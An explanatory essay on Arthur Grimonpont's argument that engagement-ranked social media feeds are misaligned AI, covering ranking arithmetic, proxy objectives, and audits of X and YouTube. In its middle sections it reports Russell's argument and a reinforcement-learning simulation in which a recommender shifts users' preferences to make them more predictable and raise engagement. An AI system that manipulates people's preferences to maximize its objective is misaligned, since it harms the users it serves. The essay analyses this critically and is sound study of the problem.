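# Arthur Grimonpont on recommender systems as misaligned AI already in use

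## Arthur Grimonpont, his book and its central claim

Arthur Grimonpont is a French engineer who wrote *Algocratie*, a 2022 book about the power that social media algorithms hold over public life. His subject is the recommender system, the software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees on platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X. He argues that these systems are optimized to capture attention, and that this harms their users and public debate. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems come to act against people's interests, call such a system misaligned AI, though they apply the term more often to chatbots and autonomous agents than to video feeds. If the term also applies to recommender systems, misaligned AI has been in mass use for more than a decade.

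### From food and climate to the feed

Grimonpont trained as an engineer, works as a consultant and came to the subject of social media through his work on climate change. In June 2025 he told the story to the Catalan newspaper Ara, in *We're trapped on social media just because everyone else is using it* (2025). He had founded an NGO on climate change and food production, and its team spent time and money on a study that he puts at 3,000 pages, with a source for every figure. The study reached almost no one on social media. He said the algorithms "simply didn't give a damn" because it did not catch people's attention at once.

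This is weak evidence, because a document of that length would struggle to find readers in any medium and he gave no figures for how many people saw the posts. He anticipated the objection that such material does not belong on these networks, and answered that one could just as well say the networks are not set up to prioritize important content. His answer shifts the dispute from the merits of one study to the standard platforms use to decide what gets seen, which became his subject. He thinks careful work faces "asymmetric competition" there, and that a society whose members do not share even basic information has little chance of dealing with a problem like climate change.

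By 2023 he was working for Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation based in Paris, as project manager for a charter on AI in journalism. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*, a committee of 32 people led by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa spent three months on the text, and RSF and 16 partner organisations published it on 10 November 2023. GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, lists Grimonpont as the committee's rapporteur. He presented the charter that December in an online seminar, the Reuters Institute's *Exploring RSF's new AI charter for journalism* (2023).

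Most of the charter concerns what newsrooms do with AI, but it also covers Grimonpont's older subject, recommender systems. RSF's *AI challenges regarding the right to information* (2023), a working paper for the committee, covered the distribution of news as well as its gathering and processing. The eighth of the charter's ten principles, as listed in the Thomson Foundation's *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism unveiled*, is that AI-driven personalisation and recommendation should uphold the diversity and integrity of information. But the charter addresses news organisations, so this principle does not apply to the big platforms' feeds. In a commentary backing the charter, Beckett, Deloire and Marcus (2024) were blunter about the platforms, writing that attention can be extorted or earned and that social media, with the help of recommendation algorithms, chose extortion. Christophe Deloire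 was then RSF's secretary-general, so Grimonpont was not alone there in his view of the platforms.

Grimonpont took part in a podcast episode on AI and ethics in journalism that Oxford University released in October 2024. By June 2025 he was head of AI and global issues at RSF, which had called for comprehensive regulation of AI in its report *AI and the Right to Information* (2024).

### The book

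*Algocratie* has gone through three editions in two languages. Actes Sud published the first, *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes*, in 2022. A Canadian bookseller lists it at 276 pages, with a release date of 22 November. Llibres del Segle published a 340-page Catalan translation, *Algoritmocràcia*, in 2023. Actes Sud then issued a paperback on 27 August 2025, with the subtitle *Vivre libre à l'heure des algorithmes* ("Living free in the age of algorithms"). It has 352 pages, but they measure 11 by 17.7 centimetres, against 14 by 19 for the first edition, so the higher page count doesn't necessarily mean new text.

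One bookseller's catalogue lists the paperback of *Algocratie* (2025) under the names of Grimonpont, Lou Herrmann and Jean-Marc Jancovici, a French engineer well known for his work on energy and climate. The catalogue doesn't specify a role for Herrmann or Jancovici, and both Ara and the Reuters Institute name only Grimonpont as the author, which suggests that the other two contributed to the book but didn't co-write it.

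The publishers describe a book that diagnoses a problem and then proposes a remedy. According to Actes Sud's summary of the paperback, five billion people have unknowingly handed a few technology companies the job of organising their social, political and cultural life. Social networks have become the main way people get information, so whoever builds the news feeds governs the circulation of ideas. The contest for attention follows one rule, *la sélection par le pire* (selection by the worst), under which ignorance, lies and excess beat knowledge, honesty and nuance "by default". The phrase "by default" implies that this happens when nobody intervenes, which leaves room for the book's call to build what Actes Sud terms a democracy of information. The Catalan publisher likewise promises an account of the harm social networks do, followed by mechanisms to correct it.

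In the Ara interview, Grimonpont compared asking whether there is a healthy way to be on social media to asking how to eat well in a fast-food restaurant. Following only friends does not help, he said, because the restaurant no longer hands out a menu and serves each customer whatever they are addicted to. By his figures, the algorithm recommends almost 100% of what people watch on TikTok, and it recommended 70% on YouTube a couple of years earlier. He acknowledged that propagandists operate on a large scale but did not put most of the blame on them, because most people who spread falsehoods believe them. In his view, someone who thinks the Earth is flat means no harm, but that person once had to get past an editor and now has an algorithm that spreads the theory.

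Other writers have also used the word in the book's title. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" for government by algorithm, and worried that citizens could no longer understand or contest the decisions public bodies made with it. Magos, in *Résister à l'algocratie*, used the French word in a similar sense, for algorithms so autonomous that they make decisions without human intervention, chiefly in care work and education. Bersini also called his French-language book *Algocratie* (2023), and asked in its subtitle whether we are going to give power to algorithms. Grimonpont uses the word for the power of platform algorithms over social, political and cultural life. His concern would be the algorithms that shape the news people read on their phones, rather than, as in Danaher's sense, the software a benefits office uses to reject claims.

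### How a recommender system orders a feed

Platforms are so large that some kind of automatic sorting is unavoidable. Users of social networks publish tens or even hundreds of millions of items a day, according to Enssib's *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a French guide to the subject, and operators handle them with two main types of algorithm. Moderation algorithms detect content that breaks the law or the platform's rules, then remove it, cut off its advertising income or make it harder to see. Recommendation algorithms determine who sees which parts of the far larger mass of permitted content. The French researcher David Chavalarias points out in Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026) that platforms filter the information that reaches people and also choose who receives the messages those people send.

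Designs differ from one company to the next, but a typical system goes through four steps each time somebody opens the app.

A recommender system can't evaluate a hundred million posts in the fraction of a second before a screen loads, so it first uses quick, rough methods to narrow the pool to hundreds or thousands of candidates. These include recent posts from accounts the user follows, items liked by people with similar habits, and videos like the ones the user finished yesterday.

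The next step, prediction, is the reason recommender systems count as AI. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share, watch to the end or hide each candidate item. The model is trained on records of past behaviour, each of which pairs the platform's data about a user and an item with what the user then did. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match those records as closely as possible.

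The third step turns the predictions into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The company sets the weights. In the last step, the system sorts the candidates by score, applies a few rules, such as avoiding long runs of posts from the same account and reserving a slot for an advertisement, and fills the screen. It then records what the user does next as new training data.

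Suppose a recommender system is choosing whether to put a sourced article about a town's water supply or an angry video about the town's mayor at the top of a user's feed. It gives a like a weight of 1, and a comment or a share a weight of 10.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Probability of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water article | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
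| Angry video | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.36 |

The video wins easily. If the company counted only likes, the article would come first, by 0.10 to 0.06, with the same user and predictions. The company could also add another term to the sum, such as the probability that the user would answer yes if asked whether the post was worth the time. If that probability is 0.6 for the article and 0.2 for the video, and its weight is 5, the article leads again, by 3.40 to 2.36. The same method can therefore produce different kinds of feed, depending on what somebody chooses to include in the sum.

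No term in the table measures whether the video is true, so its accuracy affects the calculation only if it changes how much people react. When Grimonpont told Ara that "the algorithm knows" which content captures people, this means that the model gives such content higher probabilities in the second step. The model can rank a hateful post first without any concept of hatred or polarisation.

Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. The scores in the table are engagement scores. Amplification is the extra exposure that a recommender system gives an item compared with a stated baseline. If the angry video reaches 50,000 people through the ranked feed and would have reached 10,000 in a feed that showed the newest posts first, the system has amplified it fivefold against that baseline. The figure would differ with another baseline, so a claim that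 a platform amplifies something is incomplete unless it states the baseline.

### Objectives, proxies and misalignment

A system's objective is the quantity its makers build or train it to maximize. In the example above, it is the weighted sum. Objectives have to be measurable, but what people want from a product often isn't, so engineers commonly choose a proxy objective, which is something measurable that tends to correlate with what people want.

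Suppose someone pays for a Spanish app in the hope of one day holding a conversation in Madrid. The app cannot observe that conversation, so the company has its software choose exercises that maximise the number of days in a row on which the learner opens the app. This works well enough at first, because people who practise daily tend to improve. But a simpler way to lengthen the streak is to set exercises so easy that nobody gets discouraged. After a year the learner has opened the app every day but still cannot order lunch in Spanish. The software works as its engineers designed it, but maximising the proxy, the streak, no longer serves the learner's goal of holding a conversation.

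An AI system is misaligned when its objective or behaviour conflicts with the interests of the people it is supposed to serve. The Spanish app is misaligned with its learners, but it may suit the company's shareholders if long runs of daily use sell subscriptions. The word "misaligned" is therefore uninformative unless it is clear whose interests are at stake. The conflict also has to be substantial, because almost any measurable target departs a little from what people want, and if small departures counted, all software with a target would be misaligned.

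In these terms, Grimonpont's claim is that large platforms' recommender systems have human attention as their objective, and that pursuing it conflicts with the interests of their users and of a public that needs some common facts to argue from. He says these systems routinely amplify false, divisive and hateful content, whether or not anyone intends it. He blames the rules under which platforms compete for attention, which he thinks a democracy can change.

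## Why a recommender system might count as misaligned AI

Grimonpont argues by comparison, with restaurants and shopping malls, and has not set out a formal case that recommender systems are misaligned AI. A reconstruction of that case from his remarks needs four premises:

1. Recommender systems are AI systems that pursue an objective their operators have set.
2. The objective is engagement, because advertising pays for the platforms and advertisers pay for attention.
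3. When a system pushes engagement hard, the result departs from what users and society want.
4. Operators profit from engagement, so they will not correct this themselves.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to call the systems misaligned with users and the public. Premise 4 concerns whether the problem will last, and Grimonpont needs it to conclude that legal intervention is necessary.

### What Grimonpont says and what he leaves implicit

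In the Ara interview, Grimonpont states premises 2 and 3 outright. He calls social networks "perfect attention-grabbing machines" and says that people spend two and a half hours a day on them. He says their owners present them as public squares but run them as shopping malls, with as much advertising as they can fit. He states premise 3 through his fast-food comparison. He adds that nobody in a burger restaurant thinks the meal is healthy, and that people who scroll through poor content know it is poor.

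Premise 4 is only implied. Grimonpont wants governments to force platforms to amplify quality content, which suggests he does not expect them to do it voluntarily. On premise 1, he talks about algorithms in the interview and uses the term AI only for chatbots. Actes Sud's summary of the 2022 edition of *Algocratie* comes a little closer to the premise by calling for resistance to the power and "autonomie" of algorithms. Stuart Russell and Lê Nguyên Hoang, two AI researchers, have made related arguments in stronger terms. Neither is mentioned in the interview or in the publisher's summaries of the two French editions, so these sources give no evidence that Grimonpont took the idea from them.

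Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since a machine-learning model makes the predictions behind the ranking. Premise 2 probably describes the cause too narrowly. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon say that the most popular recommender systems optimize for metrics that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks and time spent. They include Netflix, which made its money from subscriptions when they wrote. If they are right, a platform could give up advertising and still optimize for viewing time, because viewing time is easy to measure.

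Premise 3 is harder to support because the fast-food comparison assumes a standard of health, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent is for a feed. Grimonpont cites a University of Chicago study of students who use TikTok. By his account, they wanted about 50 euros a month to give it up alone, but would have paid 30 dollars a month to leave if their friends left too. People can evidently use a product heavily and still wish it didn't exist. But these students stayed because their friends did, which could also happen on an app that showed posts in order of date, so the case against the recommender system has to rest on how it chooses posts.

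### When viewing time and value come apart

Suppose a recommender system is choosing between two videos for a viewer. She would watch video A for 4 minutes and later rate it 8 out of 10. She would watch video B for 7 minutes and rate it 3, perhaps because its title promises a revelation that never arrives. A system with viewing time as its objective ranks B first. It is working correctly, and its prediction of 7 minutes may be accurate.

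One pair of videos proves little, because people generally do watch for longer when they like something, which makes viewing time a reasonable proxy. Premise 3 therefore depends on the words "pushed hard". Suppose viewing time depends on both how good a video is and how well it keeps viewers waiting. A system that picks the longest-watched videos out of billions will select for both, and viewers may still benefit overall. The problem gets worse when creators respond. If keeping viewers waiting takes less effort than making a good video, creators will do more of it, and viewing time will become a worse guide to quality than it was when the engineers chose it. Hoang, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as len.hoang.lnh, says creators adapt to even small changes in a recommender system, much as website owners adapt to search engines, and regards this as a central difficulty.

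YouTube's own history supports premise 3. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, its vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, described how the company changed what it measures. It first relied on clicks, but in 2011 it learned that a click doesn't mean someone watched. His example is a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and keeps landing on people in their bedrooms talking about the match. YouTube added viewing time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people can also spend a long time on videos they don't value, as Goodrow did on nights when he stayed up late watching random videos. So the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and measuring "valued watchtime", which counts only the minutes spent on videos that get four or five.

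The platforms' main reply to critics such as Grimonpont is that they optimize for satisfaction as well as attention. Including satisfaction changes the example, so that A's rating becomes four stars out of five and B's becomes one and a half.

| | Minutes watched | Rating out of 10 | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Video B | 7 | 3 | 0 |

On valued minutes alone, A would come first, but YouTube combines several signals. If the score were minutes watched plus some weight *w* times valued minutes, A would score 4 + 4*w* and B would score 7, so A would come first only if *w* were above 0.75. Outsiders can't look up the real weight. Goodrow writes that the system follows no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer. Tubefilter (2021) reported that a YouTube user asked him a very similar question, comparing two and a half minutes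 of a short video with three minutes of a longer one. He answered that it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying, and added that satisfaction came second to "responsibility".

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, doubts YouTube's reply. It says evidence suggests that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers about the algorithm. Even by YouTube's account, satisfaction is also a proxy. Most viewers never fill in the survey, so a model predicts their answers, and YouTube checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

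Viewers' satisfaction also doesn't establish what society wants. When YouTube introduced a survey-based measure of this kind, Arab News reported that it did so despite concerns about trapping people in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion. Goodrow accepts part of this point, writing that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. The company therefore has human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, trains a model on their judgements and demotes what the model flags. YouTube's more recent description of the system, *Recommendations*, again cites satisfaction surveys and external evaluators.

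Premise 2 is too simple for YouTube, because engagement is only part of the objective and nobody outside the company can say how large a part. Premise 3 is better supported, since the company twice found that its measure had drifted from what viewers wanted.

### Russell and the predictable user

In the example of videos A and B, the viewer's tastes stay fixed and the system serves them badly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued something more alarming in *Human Compatible* (2019), that a system designed to maximize clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". It is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

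A change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system has shown her is a preference shift. Simple arithmetic shows when a system would gain from one. Suppose it will show a user 100 items. If it sticks to what she likes now, she clicks on each with probability 0.5, which yields 50 clicks on average. Alternatively, it can spend the first 10 items on material that she likes less, at 0.4, but that changes her tastes so that she clicks on the remaining 90 with probability 0.7:

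10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.7 = 4 + 63 = 67

The second course yields 17 more clicks and pulls ahead after the fifteenth item. But a system that looks only at the next click will never choose it, because at each of the first ten steps it picks 0.5 over 0.4. Accepting the early loss makes sense only for a system that optimizes over at least 16 items here. Such a system can learn to do this by trial and error over long enough sequences, without a theory of the user's mind, provided that training credits the later clicks to the earlier recommendations.

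A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks can still shift preferences by accident. If the item most likely to get a click today also narrows the user's tastes, the system will show it to get the click. In slides on recommender systems and preference change, Franklin (2022) describes how a narrow selection of content makes users more predictable, often without anyone intending it, and how this benefits the system's owners.

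Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would be lost among random noise and the much larger gains from matching existing tastes. The point about noise seems weak for a big platform. If the second course raised the later probability only to 0.52, it would yield 50.8 clicks instead of 50, a difference too small to see in one user's behaviour but clear in a comparison of a few thousand users. His other point is stronger. A system that can still gain easily from better matching is less likely to find the harder gains from changing people. Extreme content may also attract clicks at once, in which case it would spread without any long-term effect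 on preferences.

Russell later helped test the mechanism in simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modelled artificial users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All the users start near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. After each list of items, users drift towards tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that they trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, to maximize long-term engagement.

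The researchers scored each recommender on the engagement it got. They then scored the same choices of content by the tastes users had at the start, and by the tastes users would have developed if shown items at random. They also trained a long-run recommender whose objective included those two standards.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random items |
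|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with the added standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Both recommenders moved users in the same direction, but the long-run one moved them much further from where they began and got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. With the long-run recommender, what users ended up consuming was worth about nothing by their original tastes. Adding the two standards to the objective largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%, which gives some idea of how much an operator might have to give up.

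The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which manipulation is rewarded. They say that not all real settings will have that property, and that nobody had yet measured how far harmful preference shifts occur in practice. They report that deployed recommenders have traditionally optimized for the short term, but that long-term optimization was a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta and significant gains in real-world performance. Facebook, for instance, has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. So by 2022 some large platforms were working with the kind of training that creates an incentive to manipulate users. This evidence doesn't show whether their systems did so, and Russell's claim, made in the present tense in 2019, went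 further than it supports.

Grimonpont's argument doesn't need it. Premise 3 holds if a system serves people's existing weaknesses, as in the fast-food comparison.

### Hoang's case for taking feeds seriously

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and AI safety researcher who co-founded the video recommendation project Tournesol, argued in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (2020) that aligning the algorithms already in use should be today's greatest priority, even for people who mainly worry about far more capable AI. Other AI safety researchers might agree that video recommenders are misaligned but consider them a minor problem compared with systems that could escape human control. Hoang disagrees, and he gave his reasons in forum comments from the same period.

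One argument concerns the power of recommender systems. Many AI safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that you can't infer a system's goal from how capable it is. A highly capable system might have the goal of making paperclips. Hoang infers that nobody should judge a system harmless because its task sounds trivial. He argues that people who worry about powerful maximizers should look for the most sophisticated ones in existence. He thought those were recommender systems, which had received much more money and computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

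That comparison is now out of date. In an August 2024 interview for Bello's *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024), Russell cited estimates that spending on general-purpose AI would reach 500 billion dollars by the end of the year. The inference also has a gap, because a system that does a trivial task could be either weak or strong. In the same interview, Russell said that the greatest risk would come from combining long-term planning with direct access to the world, for example through bank accounts and email. Recommender systems have a narrower task, which is to rank items.

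Hoang's better argument is that recommender systems are already in place and already steer a great deal of human attention. He says YouTube gets more views than Google gets searches, and that recommendations produce 70% of those views. Grimonpont used the same percentage in 2025, but Hoang's link for it leads to coverage of a 2018 technology fair, so the figure may be older than Grimonpont suggested. Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021), the French version of Goodrow's post, says only that recommendations drive more than half of viewing, which is still enough for Hoang's argument. He treats the systems as a risk factor because they make other disasters harder to prevent by drawing people's attention, including that of very able people, away from them. He calls the neglected subjects "mute news". Grimonpont's study of climate and food would be an example.

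Hoang also warns that people too readily think they understand these systems. When he wrote, YouTube received 500 hours of new video a minute, or about 82 years of video a day. Employees can look at only a tiny fraction of what the system processes, so nobody can say with confidence how its training data have biased it. That uncertainty is a good reason to study the systems closely, but it isn't evidence that they are either harmful or harmless.

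Hoang's use of the word "aligned" also raises a difficulty. In the 2020 post he hoped that aligned recommender systems would promote vaccination, concern for farm animals and interest in long-term risks. A viewer who came for cooking videos and got footage of factory farms might well call that system misaligned, because it would be serving the public interest as Hoang sees it instead of showing her what she wanted.

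### Misaligned with whom?

One objection to the whole argument also turns on whose interests count. Franklin writes that the algorithms are doing what they were designed to do, which is to make money for their owners by increasing the time people spend online. If so, one could say that the AI is working as its owner intends, and that the problem is a conflict of interest between owner and user. On this view, such conflicts existed long before computers, and calling this one misalignment would only make it sound more mysterious.

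The objection is right about some cases and wrong about others. A system can be misaligned with its designers when it does something they didn't want. YouTube's early reliance on clicks fits this description, since the company was as unhappy with the result as the tennis fan was and changed the objective. Sensational, tabloid-style videos are another example. Goodrow recounts that when YouTube demoted them, total viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, which means the system had been recommending videos that reduced the viewing time the company wanted.

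A system can also suit its designer and be misaligned with its users, like the Spanish app. If video B earns more advertising revenue than video A, and the company recommends B despite knowing that viewers regret it, the system is working as the company intends. It still harms users, so it is misaligned in the sense that Russell gave to the control problem in the Bello interview, where he asked how to make sure that AI systems never act "contrary to human interests". Better engineering helps a company that wants to serve users and doesn't know how, but a company that doesn't want to serve them needs pressure from a law, a competitor or a public scandal.

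According to Premise 4, the platforms are operators of this unwilling kind, but the evidence is mixed. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* that the algorithm was recommending more flat-earth than round-earth videos. He could not get his colleagues to recognize a problem, so he left and in 2017 began AlgoTransparency, which tracks what platforms recommend. The imbalance he saw may not reflect a fault in the algorithm, because Goodrow says that users upload far more flat-earth videos than round-earth ones, in which case a system that picked at random would also recommend more of them. The colleagues' indifference is more relevant to the premise, though it is one man's account.

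On the other side, YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views in 2012. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" content, such as conspiracy theories. It says this led to a 70% drop in the time people in the United States spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. Goodrow insists that responsibility is good for business, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside such material. If he is right, these corrections show a company acting in its own interest where that interest coincides with the public's. Advertisers have no such objection to the harmless, forgettable videos that keep someone up until two in the morning. Premise 4 is most plausible for those videos, and YouTube claims to have dealt with the problem they pose through valued watchtime.

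Competition strengthens the premise. Grimonpont told Ara that hundreds of alternative platforms exist but lose the competition for attention because nobody designed them to win it. By the same logic, an operator that gave up much engagement for its users' sake would risk losing them to a rival that hadn't. He concluded that a technical solution isn't enough "because the problem is political", which puts him closer to Franklin's diagnosis than the phrase "misaligned AI" suggests.

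Hoang would reply that the technical problem remains even after the political one is solved. A law might require a platform to serve its users, but its engineers would still have to decide how much weight to give a four-star rating relative to three more minutes of watching. Hoang thinks aligning recommender systems may be harder than aligning human-level AI, because people have to get the objective right without such an AI to help them. He also thinks a near-perfect recommender is far out of reach, but that many small changes could do a lot of good.

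## What experiments show about engagement-driven feeds

Arithmetic and simulations show what a recommender system could do, but researchers have also studied existing systems. They have copied real people's feeds, asked those people what they thought of the posts, and in some cases changed the feeds and checked whether opinions changed. Much of this work concerns X, formerly Twitter, where users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one that serves as a baseline. Such research can test three claims Grimonpont made to Ara: that algorithms select most of what people watch, that they amplify false, divisive and hateful content, and that users are trapped.

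### How much the algorithm selects

Grimonpont's figure of 70% for YouTube dates from 2020 at the latest, and probably from 2018, but his argument would be just as strong with Google's vaguer "more than half". Ara gives no source for Grimonpont's figure of almost 100% for TikTok.

These percentages don't show how much recommendations change what people watch. Suppose a tennis fan opens YouTube, sees her favourite channel's new video on the home page and clicks on it. The view counts as recommended, though she might have searched for the video anyway. To measure the system's influence, researchers have to compare what it shows a person with what that person would otherwise have seen.

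*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with data from the summer of 2023. Of the American users surveyed, 76% were on the ranked feed, "For you", which is X's default. The other 24% had switched to "Following", which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The ranked feed reorders those posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 42% in the chronological one, while news organisations supplied 11%, compared with 27%.

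Ranking has a considerable effect, but users' choices still matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the accounts people follow largely shape even a ranked feed. But they also found that the algorithm affects whom people follow, so the longer someone uses a ranked feed, the harder it is to tell which parts of it reflect her own choices.

Grimonpont seems to describe a loss of news on Facebook similar to the one on X. The English text of his Ara interview, which reads like a machine translation, quotes him as saying that Facebook's amplification of news quadrupled between 2018 and 2024, and that this could be called the largest act of censorship in history. These statements contradict each other, so he presumably meant that amplification was cut, perhaps to a quarter, but the sentence is too garbled to be evidence of the cut's size.

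Another of his Facebook figures doesn't support the conclusion he draws from it. He says the company deletes 6 billion fake accounts a year, which suggests to him that fake accounts outnumber real ones. But the number deleted in a year doesn't show how many exist at once. Six billion a year is about 16 million a day, so if the typical fake account lasted one day, about 16 million would exist at any moment, plus any that Facebook fails to catch. By his count, 3 billion people use Facebook every day.

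### Angry posts that users say they don't want

A ranked feed may contain more anger than a chronological one because the algorithm exploits people's weaknesses, or because people like angry posts and the algorithm selects for what they like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit of Twitter to distinguish these explanations, published as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had worked on the simulation of preference shifts the year before.

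In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the tweet attacked the other side and how it made them feel about that side.

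The researchers report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly happier, by 0.12. The researchers had predicted the rise in happiness, but they had wrongly expected readers to feel less angry, sad and anxious.

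Users valued the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18, but over all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06. Grimonpont's comparison with fast food, which people eat knowing that it is bad for them, therefore fits the political tweets much better than the feed as a whole. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor measure of what users said they valued, at least for politics.

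Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before, so people who say they want less hostility may only want less of it directed at themselves.

The audit captured only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They also graded every tweet, which people don't normally stop to do. The algorithm influences even the chronological baseline, since users find some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and people may have learned to write tweets that the ranking promotes. The comparison could therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

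*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 715 American users of X by asking about their values instead of individual posts. The survey used Shalom Schwartz's list of nineteen basic values, which include tradition, security and caring for others, according to Petrova (2026) in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. An AI model then labelled the values expressed by posts in each participant's chronological and ranked feeds. Suppose someone cares a lot about nature and little about tradition. If posts about nature make up 10% of her chronological feed but 6% of her ranked one, while posts about tradition go from 5% to 8%, the algorithm is misaligned with her values.

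The accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but what the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with those values. The algorithm boosted posts about conformity, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others, dependability and nature. The mismatch appeared among supporters of both parties and was larger for Democrats, by a factor of more than four according to the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East. That ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the mismatch, which may be small for both groups.

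The researchers think replies explain much of the mismatch between users' values and their feeds. They tracked what participants did on X for a day and found that likes and reposts generally went to posts that fitted people's values. Replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. X gives a reply much more weight than a like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates this by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most engagement consists of likes, which generally go to content people agree with, and the problem comes from the weight X gives the rarer replies. This feedback loop is an inference, since nobody changed the weight of replies to see whether the mismatch shrank. Ziv Epstein,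 the first author, told 404 Media that he would need more research to explain the gap between the parties, which might reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X.

X may since have changed the system. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, stated that the company had adjusted the algorithm and cut recommendations of rage-inducing posts by an order of magnitude. He offered no supporting data. If he is right, the company was able to reduce the amplification fairly quickly, so it was not an unavoidable result of ranking posts for hundreds of millions of people.

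An audit from June 2026, before that statement, found a similar political imbalance. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's ranked feed contained 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content than the chronological feed. Toxic content increased by 80% for left-leaning users but did not change significantly for right-leaning users.

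Grimonpont told Ara that feeds favour the far right because far-right leaders rely more on false, divisive or hateful messages, which algorithms amplify. The X studies found a tilt to the right, but they measured conservative content in general, not the far right. In the 2023 data of Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3% more likely. The June 2026 audit found that the feed amplified right-leaning content by 22% for left-leaning users and 24.5% for right-leaning ones, and didn't amplify left-leaning content for either group. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk took over. This fits Grimonpont's explanation better than one based on Musk's ownership,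 but it doesn't show that the tone of the posts caused the tilt.

The evidence for his claim is weaker for YouTube. Critics long suspected that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extreme videos, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and colleagues that traced such paths through recommended channels. Milli and colleagues point to later studies which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so they may already have been looking for this material. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, which may account for part of the difference. Results from X don't necessarily apply to other platforms.

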